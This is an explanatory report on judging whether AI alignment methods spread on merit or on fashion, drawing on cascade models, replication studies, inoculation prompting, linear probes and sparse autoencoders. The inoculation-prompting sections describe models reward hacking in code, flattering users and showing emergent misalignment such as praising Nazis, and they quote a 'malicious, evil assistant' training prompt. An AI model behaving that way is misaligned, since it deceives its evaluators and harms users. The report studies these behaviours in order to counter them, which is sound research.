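# Signals that an alignment method spread on merit and not on fashion

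## Merit, fashion and the other reasons an alignment method spreads

AI alignment is the problem of getting capable AI systems to pursue aims and behave in ways that fit human values. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) requires this fit to hold in the worst case, including when someone is trying to break the system or when it meets conditions unlike those of its training. An alignment method is a technique for making AI systems behave as intended, or for finding out whether they do. Some methods are used only in the paper that introduced them, while others spread quickly and take up a large share of the field's students, grants and computing.

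An alignment method can spread because it works, because other people are using it, or because it is cheap to run and easy to publish with. The difference matters to anyone who has to commit to a method without being able to test it, such as a funder reading proposals or a research lead deciding what a team should learn. These kinds of success look much alike from the outside, particularly early on. A wrong guess can waste a grant, and a developer may end up relying on a safety tool that does not work.

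### What alignment methods look like

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) splits the field into "forward alignment", which means training systems to behave well, and "backward alignment", which means gathering evidence about whether they do and governing them accordingly.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for cases where the examples used to train a language model contain bad habits along with good ones, as they often do. A set of coding solutions, for instance, may include reward hacks, programs that pass the test by hard-coding the expected answer without solving the problem. Cleaning the data can be expensive. Developers using inoculation prompting instead keep the examples and change the instruction that goes with each one, adding an explicit request for the bad behaviour (code that passes the visible test and fails on everything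 else). After training, users give the model ordinary prompts. The hypothesis is that a model trained this way shows the bad behaviour only on request.

The team tried this on reward hacking in code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, flattery of users who get their maths wrong, and abusive replies to Reddit posts. With a well-chosen prompt, the unwanted behaviour fell in all four settings and the models kept most of the skill they were meant to learn. The prompt's wording mattered a good deal. In the maths setting, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Most of the experiments used models of two to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

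Two measurement tools, linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), come up repeatedly. Both work on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one property. To build one, a researcher collects texts that have the property (say, requests for help with something harmful) and texts that lack it, runs them through the model and records the activations. The researcher then fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Checking a new text takes little extra computation because the model already computes the activations, and the probe only adds a weighted sum. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses. Someone has to define the property and label the examples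 beforehand, and a probe finds a correlation, so it may detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by spreading each one across many neurons. An SAE is a small two-layer network trained to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder reconstructs the original activations, imperfectly, from the few nonzero entries. Researchers call the entries features and try to name each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Many features turn out to have a recognisable meaning. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how much the reconstruction loses. Researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with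 the output of an SAE with 16 million features, and the model's performance dropped to that of one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

A probe is useful for detecting a concept that researchers have already specified, while an SAE may reveal something nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that this kind of discovery is the SAE's strength, even if it is weaker for acting on known concepts.

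### Levels of uptake

Uptake is other people's use of a method. It comes in levels, which differ mainly in what the adopter stands to lose.

| Level | What the adopter does | Typical cost | Loss if the method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing | Mentions the method in a paper | Minutes | Almost nothing |
| Running | Applies it to their own model or data | Days or weeks, some computing | One wasted experiment |
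| Extending | Builds a variant or a research project on it | Months, often a grant or a thesis | A stalled project |
| Deploying | Relies on it in a system that people use | Engineering, upkeep, responsibility for errors | Harm to users and to the developer |

People who stand to lose more if a method fails have more reason to check it first, and at higher levels of adoption, such as deployment, they also find out sooner whether it works. Google DeepMind, for example, deployed probes to catch people misusing its Gemini models for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a problem that someone who only cites probes would not run into. Training probes to cope with very long inputs was hard enough that the team designed a new type, more elaborate than a plain linear probe. The best ones performed about as well as classifiers built on full Gemini models, at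 a fraction of the cost.

The ladder is an imperfect guide to how carefully people have examined a method. A doctoral student who spends months extending a popular method may have less at stake than that effort suggests, because the work may be published whether or not the method is any good.

### Merit has two parts

A method has merit if it does what its authors claim, and does it better than the baseline (the simplest existing method for the same task), on a problem that matters for safety.

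Wichers and colleagues tested whether inoculation prompting works at all and whether it beats a simpler method. For the first test, they compared it with training on the same flawed data without the added instruction. For the second, they compared it with leaving training alone and adding a safety instruction only when the model is in use. In the main coding experiment, every inoculation prompt they tried beat this simpler method. They also trained with instructions unrelated to the fault, such as a ban on writing in C#. These did much worse, which suggests that the effect doesn't come from adding just any odd sentence to the prompt.

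A method can do what its authors claim and still add nothing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped them clean up a dataset. The SAE features revealed trivial formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a bracket at the end, which a classifier could have relied on. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on this kind of task with simple methods that don't use SAEs. Such comparisons also need a strong baseline. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, the team describes being misled several times by promising SAE results, only for the advantage to disappear when they searched harder for a good baseline.

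The choice of problem matters because a research field can easily judge its work by its own measures. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can report sparser features and more accurate reconstruction of the activations, but neither is useful to someone with no prior interest in SAEs. Smith and colleagues therefore chose a downstream task, detecting harmful requests, which can be described without mentioning SAEs. SAEs did worse than linear probes on it, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that simple random baselines could match trained SAEs. Sharkey and colleagues consider a fair comparison with baselines on real tasks the highest standard for an interpretability tool, and wrote in 2025 that such comparisons on tasks nobody had cherry-picked were still fairly uncommon.

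### Fashion and convenience

An alignment method spreads on merit if far fewer people, or none, would have adopted it had it not worked. It spreads on fashion if people adopt it because others have, whether or not it works. One way to apply these definitions is to estimate how many people would still have adopted the method if it had the same well-known authors and attractive demonstration but did not work. The extreme case of fashion is an information cascade, in which each adopter follows the earlier ones and disregards their own evidence.

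Some of those people would be adopting the method for convenience rather than imitating anybody, because it is cheap, has ready tools or is easy to publish on. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives examples from the history of computing of ideas that won because they suited the hardware and software of the day, not because they were better than their rivals. SAEs benefited from convenience too, because Smith and colleagues' team had released Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made SAEs for Google's Gemma models, which let newcomers begin a project without paying to train their own. Convenience can also be part of a method's merit. A monitor that checks every request a company receives must be cheap to run, so the low cost of a linear probe is a good reason to choose it.

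Most uptake mixes all three causes. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied one case through interviews and laboratory observation. In the early 1980s, many American cancer researchers turned to oncogenes, cancer-causing genes that arise from normal genes in the cell. The US National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987, and their funding rose from $5.5 million to $103.2 million. Much of the attraction was convenience. Laboratories could work from published "cookbooks", order materials by post and expect publishable results quickly. One graduate student switched topics after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." By 1984, in Fujimura's judgement, researchers were joining "primarily because it was a bandwagon". Yet her interviewees were also excited by questions they had no other way of asking,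 and the science was sound. J. Michael Bishop, one of the theory's leading advocates, shared a Nobel Prize in 1989 for work on the origin of these genes. A bandwagon can therefore help explain why later adopters joined without showing whether the method is good.

Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, similarly criticised research on how innovations spread. Most of it assumed that innovations benefit their adopters, which made it hard to ask how inefficient ones spread or why organisations reject efficient ones. He argued that the processes behind good and bad adoptions may operate at the same time.

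Fashion can also change the evidence on merit. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a class of models that wins recognition attracts follow-up work and tuning, which improve its results. A popular method may outscore a neglected one partly because people have spent more time on it. SAEs received this kind of attention too, but Smith and colleagues, who had put a lot of their own effort into the method, ended up speculating that the field had over-invested in it.

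### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evaluators can't rerun history with a version of the method that fails, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how much each piece of evidence should count. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the method has merit, divided by the probability of seeing it if the method has none. Multiplying the prior odds that the method has merit by this ratio gives the updated odds.

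Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 popular methods have merit. Twelve of those 20 have more than 200 citations, and so do 40 of the other 80. The likelihood ratio for heavy citation is 60% divided by 50%, or 1.2. Of the 52 heavily cited methods, 12 have merit, which is 23%, hardly better than the 20% among all 100. Now suppose that outside teams have reproduced the main result of 8 of the methods with merit and 4 of the others. The likelihood ratio for reproduction is 40% divided by 5%, or 8, and two-thirds of the reproduced methods have merit.

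A signal that is equally common among good methods and merely fashionable ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the evaluator's opinion, however impressive it looks.

Missing evidence also has a ratio, often a weak one. In the example, 60% of the good methods and 95% of the others lack a replication, so the lack of one lowers the chance that a method is good only from 20% to about 14%. The real effect may be smaller. Navaie checked ten alignment papers in a pilot study, and none of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt by outsiders to make a system fail) of its central claim. The sample is small, only one person read the papers, and a new paper can hardly cite a later replication. Still, if nearly every method lacks this kind of support, its absence is only weak evidence against any one of them.

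Five signals plausibly distinguish merit from fashion: independent replications, follow-up studies that report negative results, use by sceptics and rival groups, adoption in safety practice for deployed systems, and how citing papers use the method. An outsider can check each of them without running an experiment, using published papers, public code and the safety documents that AI companies release.

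## Why the number of adopters says little

Researchers usually know what colleagues elsewhere are working on before they choose a method, and it is reasonable for them to treat those colleagues' choices as information. A method's 300 users are therefore weaker evidence of its merit than 300 independent verdicts would be. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how quickly this can make later choices worthless as evidence, even when everyone reasons perfectly.

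### The arithmetic of a cascade

In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has some private evidence, such as a small trial, which points the right way with probability p. Each can also see what earlier people decided, but not the evidence they had. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

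Suppose p = 70% and the method is good. Ana decides first, using only her own trial, so she adopts with probability 70%. Ben can tell from her adoption that her trial went well. He adopts if his own trial also went well, and tosses a coin if it went badly, because the two results cancel out. The chance that both adopt is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½), or 59.5%. For a bad method, it would be 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 19.5%.

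Carla comes next and sees two adoptions. Their likelihood ratio is 59.5 divided by 19.5, about 3.1. If her own trial goes badly, she multiplies this by 0.3/0.7, which still leaves odds of about 1.3 to 1 in the method's favour. So she adopts the method regardless of her trial's result, and the next person can learn nothing about that result from her decision. That person is in Carla's position and adopts too, as does everyone afterwards, in what is called an information cascade. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way, so two unlucky trials can lead everyone afterwards to reject a good method.

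If Ana and Ben disagree, which happens 21% of the time, their choices cancel out and Carla starts afresh. Each pair of people thus either starts a cascade or leaves matters where they were. After ten people, only about one sequence in 2,500 would still have no cascade. To find the chance that the cascade ends on the right choice, divide the 59.5% of pairs that start a correct one by the 79% that start one at all. In general, the chance is

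p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which comes to about 75% when p is 70%. Watching everybody else has raised the group's accuracy by only five percentage points over what each member could manage alone.

An evaluator can calculate a likelihood ratio by dividing the chance that a good method ends in a cascade of adoption by the chance that a bad one does. The table compares this ratio with the ratio for one or two adopters who decided without looking at anyone else.

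| How often private evidence is right | Chance the cascade is right | Ratio for one independent adopter | Ratio for a whole cascade | Ratio for two independent adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 75% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 86% | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 90% | 94% | 9 | 15.5 | 81 |

The likelihood ratio for the cascade equals the ratio for one independent adopter multiplied by (1 + p)/(2 − p), which is always between 1 and 2, so a cascade of any size counts for less than twice as much as one person who decided alone. If p is 70%, an evaluator who gave a method a 20% chance of having merit should raise that to 37% after hearing of one independent adopter, 43% after a cascade of any size, and 58% after two independent adopters. If ten people had published their trials instead, and seven of the trials had gone well, the likelihood ratio would have been about 30.

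The number of adopters is even weaker evidence when the first adopter is respected. If the others believe that Ana's trial was even slightly more reliable than their own, Ben follows her whatever his own trial showed, and the whole cascade rests on her trial. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research that followed, mentions an old remedy. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority. A research lead collecting opinions on a method could likewise ask the junior people first.

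Public evidence improves people's chances of adopting the right thing far more than extra adopters do. In a numerical example where each person's private evidence is correct 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues found that the thousandth person was in the correct cascade 81% of the time. They then added occasional public test results, each no more reliable than one person's private evidence. With an average of one such result per thousand people, the figure rose to 86%, and with ten it rose to 98%. A cascade is easy to overturn because everyone in it knows how little evidence it rests on. A method's popularity is therefore much better evidence of merit if it has survived several public tests.

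For decades surgeons routinely removed the tonsils of millions of children, mostly without need, and the practice had spread without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938 the rate in some regions was half the national average and in others three times as high, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider this consistent with their model of cascades, though they accept that real cases usually mix cascades with other pressures to conform. They expect something similar in science, where few researchers can check the evidence for every major theory, so acceptance should depend partly on the reputation of whoever championed it first.

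Alignment research differs from the model in ways that should make cascades weaker. Researchers publish results, so others can see some of the evidence behind their choices, and in the model a group that could see everyone's private evidence would eventually settle on the truth. People can also drop a method after trying it, while Ana and Ben each decide only once. These corrections work better when people run or deploy a method than when they just cite it, and they depend on failures becoming public.

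### Settling at an arbitrary level

Perfect reasoning is a strange assumption for a theory of fads, and *Management Fads, Pedagogies, and other Soft Technologies* (Bendor, Huberman and Wu, 2018) replaces it with a cruder rule. The paper deals with practices that have little clear evidence for or against them, such as quality circles, small groups of employees who meet to solve problems at work. Possibly 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had adopted quality circles by 1985, but more than 80% of the adopters had given them up by 1987. Even in retrospect, it is hard to find firm evidence of what the circles achieved.

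In their model, each newcomer chooses between a better option, A, and a worse one, B. The chance of choosing A is

αp + (1 − α) × (the share of earlier people who chose A).

Here p is the chance that someone judging alone would pick A, and α is the weight people give their own judgement. The rest of the weight goes to imitation.

Suppose α is zero, so that people only imitate, and each option starts with one supporter. After 98 more people have chosen, A may have any number of supporters from 1 to 99, and every number is equally likely. A's share swings at first, when each choice changes it a good deal, and settles as the crowd grows and each choice matters less. A second run from the same start would probably settle at a quite different share, although to the people involved in either run, it can look as if the share had been heading for that level all along. In this extreme case, a 90%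 share is as likely for the worse option as for the better one, so the likelihood ratio of popularity is exactly 1.

Giving any weight to evidence changes the long-run result, because the share of A then drifts towards p, though the drift can be extremely slow. Bendor and colleagues estimate that the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of people who have chosen and α is the weight they give their own judgement. If that weight is one-half, the crowd has to grow about a hundredfold to cut the gap to a tenth. If it is one-tenth, the crowd has to grow about ten billion-fold, which no research field will do.

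The two models differ in what happens when new evidence counts against a popular choice. In the cascade model, people reason perfectly and know how little evidence their consensus rests on, so a single public result can reverse it. Bendor and colleagues think real people don't know this. They cite a laboratory study in which players failed to realise that some of the choices they were watching were imitations. In their model, a little new evidence moves the share only a little. When they raised p from 0.2 to 0.3 halfway through a simulated run of 1,000 choices, the path hardly changed. If they are right, a method can stay popular for years after evidence has turned against it, so its survival is weak evidence of merit.

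In both models, how informative popularity is depends on the quality of private evidence. Bendor and colleagues also draw on psychologist Leon Festinger's hypothesis that people rely more on their peers when the evidence is ambiguous. Sharkey and colleagues noted that fair comparisons of interpretability tools on real tasks were still fairly uncommon in 2025, so one would expect a lot of imitation in that field. The number of users is least informative when evaluators have little other evidence, which is also when they are most tempted to rely on it.

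### How poor methods can win without anyone choosing them

The people in these models gain nothing by adopting a bad method, but academic researchers can gain from one if it produces papers. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that this is enough for poor methods to take over, even among honest scientists who never think about strategy. Laboratories that publish more get more funding and train more students, who then start their own laboratories and keep working the way they learned to.

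A simulation followed 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, one in ten of which was true. Each laboratory had a level of effort, with higher effort meaning fewer false positives but slower work. Journals accepted every positive new result and no negative ones. At regular intervals an old laboratory closed and a successful one founded a new laboratory, which inherited the founder's methods with small random changes.

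A laboratory at the starting level of effort detected 80% of true effects and wrongly confirmed 5% of false hypotheses. The model's equations imply that a laboratory at the lowest level would wrongly confirm about 67% of false hypotheses and run more studies. It would publish nearly nine times as many new findings, but about 88% of them would be false, compared with 36% at the starting level. Effort fell over the generations of the simulation, although no laboratory decided to reduce it.

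Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, under favorable conditions. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times the credit it had earned from the original paper. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly, but it still fell to its minimum. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and because these were the most productive, they founded many of the new laboratories.

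Smaldino and McElreath looked for evidence that something like this happens outside their simulation by examining statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Low-powered studies take fewer resources to run, and methodologists have complained about them since 1962. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural science research published between 1960 and 2011, average power to detect a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement. Smaldino and McElreath call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, since it cannot show that selection was the cause. Their simulation also makes publication almost the only route to success, while real hiring committees and funders often look at the quality of the work.

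By this argument, an alignment method that nearly always yields something to write up, whether or not the result is useful, would spread through students and successful laboratories in place of one that often gives a clear negative result. Convenience can drive this spread without any fashion. Adopters who trained in the same few laboratories therefore shouldn't count as separate judges. Overlapping research teams create the same problem for replications.

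### Replaying history with songs

Models can show that popularity might not match quality, but they can't show how large the mismatch is among real people. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by letting the same market develop several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 participants, who could listen to the songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

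Some participants chose songs without seeing any download counts. The researchers assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any difference between the eight final charts came from chance and imitation. The choices of the people who saw no counts served as a measure of each song's quality.

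Showing the download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. Popular songs became more popular, but they were different songs in different worlds. Both effects grew stronger in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality, came first in one world and 40th in another. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the correlation between the charts of separate worlds as very low, though positive.

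The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. If the same is true of alignment methods, wide uptake is some evidence that a method isn't hopeless, but little evidence of whether it is excellent or merely adequate. Evaluators mostly need help with the second judgement, because few people apply for grants to work on methods that plainly fail.

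Songs are an imperfect stand-in for research methods. A listener who downloads a dull song loses nothing and learns nothing that could correct the next listener, while a team that relies on a poor safety monitor may learn that it is poor when it fails. Popularity should therefore track merit more closely in research than in music. In the experiment, though, "quality" meant only what people liked when they chose alone. Researchers choosing alone might like a method because it has good tutorials, so even without imitation, popularity would not necessarily reflect how well methods work.

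### What the shape of an adoption record can reveal

Each alignment method has only one history, and nobody can rerun it. Several researchers have instead looked for signs of imitation in the historical record.

Bentley (2018), in *Random drift versus selection in academic vocabulary*, borrowed a test from population genetics. His null model assumes that academics copy keywords from one another without regard to meaning. Each keyword on a new paper is either copied at random from the previous year's papers or, with a small probability μ, newly invented, so a word's chance of being copied depends only on how common it already is.

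Popularity still changes under random copying, for the same reason that ten coin tosses don't always give five heads. If N is the number of keywords used in a year and ν is one word's share of them, the variance of that share from one year to the next should be

V = ν(1 − ν)/N.

A word with a 4% share of 1,000 keywords would typically move by about 0.6 percentage points in a year by chance alone. For uncommon words, the formula implies that NV/ν should be close to 1, and a much higher value suggests that something besides random copying is at work. Under random copying, the fraction of a top-five or top-ten list that changes each year should also be roughly the square root of μ, the fraction of keywords that are new that year, whatever the size of the field. If 4% of keywords were new each year, one word in a top five would be replaced annually, indefinitely. If researchers choose words for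 their meaning or usefulness, which Bentley calls selection, the list may settle down.

He applied the test to four fields, treating each as the set of papers that cited one famous work. The physics works were a 1999 paper by Barabási and Albert on networks in which a few points have most of the connections, and a 1981 paper by Witten and Sander on how drifting particles clump together. The social science works were a 1998 paper by Nahapiet and Ghoshal on social capital, the value of social connections, and a 1977 book by the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu.

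| Founding work | Keywords per year, 2002–2006 | Average NV/ν for the top five words (standard error) | Turnover in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks (1999) | 2,660 | 2.33 (0.92) | Almost stopped |
| Particle clumping (1981) | 1,050 | 1.36 (0.41) | Almost stopped |
| Social capital (1998) | 885 | 2.26 (0.34) | High and steady |
| Bourdieu's book (1977) | 1,671 | 1.25 (0.16) | High and steady |

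Bentley concluded that the physicists' vocabulary showed selection and that the social scientists' looked more like random copying. The turnover figures support him. The variance figures are less helpful, because they separate newer fields from older ones rather than physics from social science. The variance figure that differs most clearly from 1, relative to its standard error, is for social capital, one of the fields he considered closer to copying. He discounted it because the words there rose and fell without direction. In the networks field, by contrast, "complex" doubled its share between 2002 and 2006 and scored 5.85. The test also assumes less invention than he found. Earlier simulations of random copying kept the rate of invention, μ, below 5%, while 13% to 52% of the keywords in his four fields were new in a given year.

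Bentley's data show that "selection" can have little to do with merit. In the networks field, the plural "networks" declined steadily while the singular "network" rose. Something favoured the singular, though it is hardly a better idea than the plural. Bentley says the test can detect selection but can't identify what people selected for. An alignment method that climbs steadily because its code is free and runs on one graphics card would pass the test as easily as one that climbs because it works.

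*Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2016) examines how the share of a population that has adopted something changes over time. It compares three reasons for adopting. Under contagion, people adopt after coming into contact with an adopter. Under conformity, modeled as a social threshold, they adopt once enough others have. Under social learning, they adopt once earlier adopters' results convince them that it is worthwhile. Merit-driven uptake should look most like social learning.

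Contagion, conformity and social learning can all produce an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Young proved that they differ in when the curve can accelerate. Contagion needs contact between someone who has adopted and someone who hasn't. In a randomly mixing population, such meetings are most common when half have adopted and become rarer after that, so growth by contagion cannot speed up past 50%, however much people vary in how easily they catch on. Under conformity or social learning, growth can keep accelerating well past halfway. In principle, a curve that is still getting steeper at 60% rules out contagion.

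Young's method of inferring why people adopted something from the adoption curve doesn't separate conformity from learning, the distinction that matters most to an evaluator, although he found that the start-up phase may give further clues. Such details would be hard to read off real data. He plots a curve that no contagion process could produce next to one that a contagion process did produce, and they look almost the same. He describes the method as a way to weigh explanations when nothing better is available, not as a substitute for data on individual adopters.

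A rival test compares how fast something rises with how fast it declines. In *Were people imitating others or exercising rational choice in on-line searches*, Bentley and Ormerod (2018) propose that things spread by imitation fade about as fast as they rose, while things chosen deliberately rise and fall at different speeds. The American first name Charlene took about two decades to reach its peak around 1950 and about two more to fall back. Names that a president or a singer suddenly made famous shot up and then declined slowly. In Google searches for "swine flu" in 30 countries in spring 2009, a faster rise went with a slower fall (a correlation of −0.74), so Bentley and Ormerod concluded that people were mostly looking for information and not copying one another. Even if the rule is sound, it is little help to a funder, who has to decide before the method has declined.

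### Why these tests are hard to use on alignment methods

Alignment is a small field, and chance movements are larger in small samples. Suppose a specialist area produces 200 keywords a year and a method accounts for 5% of them. By Bentley's formula, random copying alone would typically move that share by about 1.5 percentage points in a year. A jump from 5% to 8% would be only about twice that, even though the method's share would have grown by more than half. With 5,000 keywords, the typical movement would be 0.3 points, so the same jump would be about ten times as large and very unlikely to be chance. Many alignment methods also have only two or three years of history, which is not enough to estimate a variance or establish that turnover has stopped.

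Young's test also requires an estimate of how many people might ever adopt a method, because that total determines when it has passed 50%. For a new interpretability technique, the potential adopters could be the few hundred people who work on interpretability or every company that runs a language model. The pool is also growing, so a curve may steepen just because more people have entered the field.

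The hardest problem is telling imitation from a shared cause. When ten groups take up a method within a few months, they may be copying one another or responding to the same event. For example, groups that had never heard of each other could have started sparse autoencoder projects in the same month because Google DeepMind had just released ready-made autoencoders in Gemma Scope. A new grant programme would produce a similar pattern. The same difficulty applies to the swine flu searches, because people in all 30 countries were reacting to the same outbreak and much of the same news.

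Differences between adopters can also look like social influence. Some groups adopt early because they have more computing power or more urgent problems, while others wait until the price falls. In *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, Kandler and Steele (2009) showed that the typical adoption curve is consistent with either people learning from each other or differences of this kind. They conclude that telling the two apart requires further information about the context.

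Alignment is a small enough field that an evaluator can get some of that information by asking a handful of a method's users when they took it up, what results they had seen by then, and whether they tried anything simpler first. By interviewing cancer researchers and watching them work, Fujimura learned why they had joined the oncogene bandwagon, which she could not have learned by counting funded projects. Under the cascade model, two users who can show that they tested the method before looking at what others were doing provide more evidence of its merit than all the users who followed the crowd.

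## Independent replications

Published replications are the easiest independent tests of a method for an outsider to find. Strictly, a replication is independent only if the team repeating the result shares no authors, funding or code with the original team. Few replications in alignment research meet that standard, so an evaluator needs to know what the second team repeated and what it shared with the first.

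### Grades of replication

Replications range from running the authors' own code again to arriving at the same method without having heard of it.

| What the second team does | What success rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' code | Misreported numbers and, if the rerun uses new random seeds, a lucky run | A bug or an unfair test, which the rerun repeats |
| Rebuilds the method from the paper | A bug or an unreported trick in the authors' code | The result may hold only for the authors' choice of model and data |
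| Tries the method on other models and data | A quirk of one model or dataset | Both teams may use a poor measure of success or misunderstand why the method works |
| Reaches the method separately | Imitation as the reason for the second team's interest | Other teams may have tried the idea, failed and published nothing |

Rebuilding a method is much harder than rerunning it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running effort in which Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without their authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. Other studies have traced such failures to missing code, missing data and vague descriptions. A rebuild may therefore fail because the paper omits a necessary detail, even if the method is sound.

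Several replications are much stronger evidence than one only if they could have failed independently. In the invented example from the start of this report, a successful outside replication had a likelihood ratio of 8 and raised a method's chance of having merit from 20% to 67%. A second, equally independent success would multiply the odds by 8 again and raise the chance to 94%. But if the second team uses the first team's code and test data, its replication will probably succeed whether or not the method is good, so the chance stays close to 67%.

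### How shared authors affect agreement

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, measured the value of separate teams in a part of biology where published claims could be checked against robot-run experiments. They matched 51,292 claims that a drug raises or lowers the expression of a human gene (how actively cells use it) to data from a large programme of these experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the data showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

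Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time when they shared an author and 88.9% of the time when they came from entirely separate teams, so disagreement was ten times as common between separate teams. These figures alone don't show who was right, since a team that repeats its own work may be better at the technique. The robots' data help to settle this, because no researchers had chosen which of those results to publish.

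Claims with more supporting papers generally replicated more often. Among claims whose effect held across the robots' experimental conditions, those that mostly rested on a single paper replicated 19% more often than chance, and those with the strongest support, averaging about seven papers each, replicated 45.5% more often than chance. Danchev and colleagues then took 2,493 claims that several papers supported and scored how separate those papers were. For each pair of papers, they divided the number of shared authors by the total number of distinct authors. If a paper with four authors and one with five share two authors, the overlap is 2/7, or 29%. A claim's social independence is 1 minus the average overlap of all its pairs. They scored overlap in laboratory methods and in cited papers the same way.

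The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for claims studied by the most separate sets of authors as for claims studied by the least separate. The ratio was also 6.3 for separate methods and 5.5 for separate reading. Where a few investigators had written most of the papers on a claim, the odds were 0.36 times those for the least concentrated claims.

Each of these ratios comes from looking at one factor alone. When Danchev and colleagues put all the factors into one model, the amount of published support and the concentration of authorship accounted for most of the effect of the others. Teams that share authors also tend to share methods and reading, so we can't tell from the data which kind of separation matters most. Even so, a claim with wide support from a concentrated community had about the same predicted chance of replicating as a claim from a single paper.

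Who first confirms a claim may also matter. Among 295 well-supported claims, authorship ended up more concentrated when the original authors had helped to confirm the claim than when a separate team had confirmed it (0.62 against 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1). Danchev and colleagues call this result exploratory and suggest that outsiders may avoid a claim closely associated with one group of researchers.

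Claims about alignment methods are rarely as simple as whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's expression, so the exact ratios won't carry over. The warning about concentration probably still applies, and author lists may understate the problem in alignment because the field is small and many of its researchers have the same mentors, apply to the same funders and use the same tools. If ten teams study the ready-made SAEs in Gemma Scope, a fault in those SAEs could affect all ten papers even if no two teams share an author. An evaluator should therefore also read the acknowledgements, the funding statement and the list of borrowed code.

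### Two teams with the same idea

Inoculation prompting became public in October 2025 in two papers released on the same day with the same main title. Wichers and colleagues worked mostly with small open models. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

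They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, like praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. A single training instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced this in three datasets. A placebo instruction, worded much like a successful one but without mentioning the fault, did not. Together, the two papers showed the effect in large and small models and for quite different faults, so it can't be a quirk of one model or dataset.

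According to the papers' joint announcement, the two groups discovered each other too late for a merger to make sense. They agreed on a release date and on a name, which Tan's group had proposed. The papers have seven and eleven authors, with none in common, so they would score perfectly on Danchev's measure of social independence. But Tan's team thanks Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the other paper, for feedback. Both teams also knew the original study of emergent misalignment, which Tan and another member of his team had helped write. In that study, training on insecure code did not appear to cause broad misalignment if the user had asked for such code for educational purposes, which is close to the idea of inoculation.

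Neither team took up the method because the other had succeeded with it, so their results count as nearly independent trials. Their common starting point makes it less surprising that they had the same idea. A third paper from the same month, by Azarbal and colleagues, reported that a similar technique worked in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. It shares three authors with Wichers's paper, so it adds less independent evidence than a paper from a separate team would.

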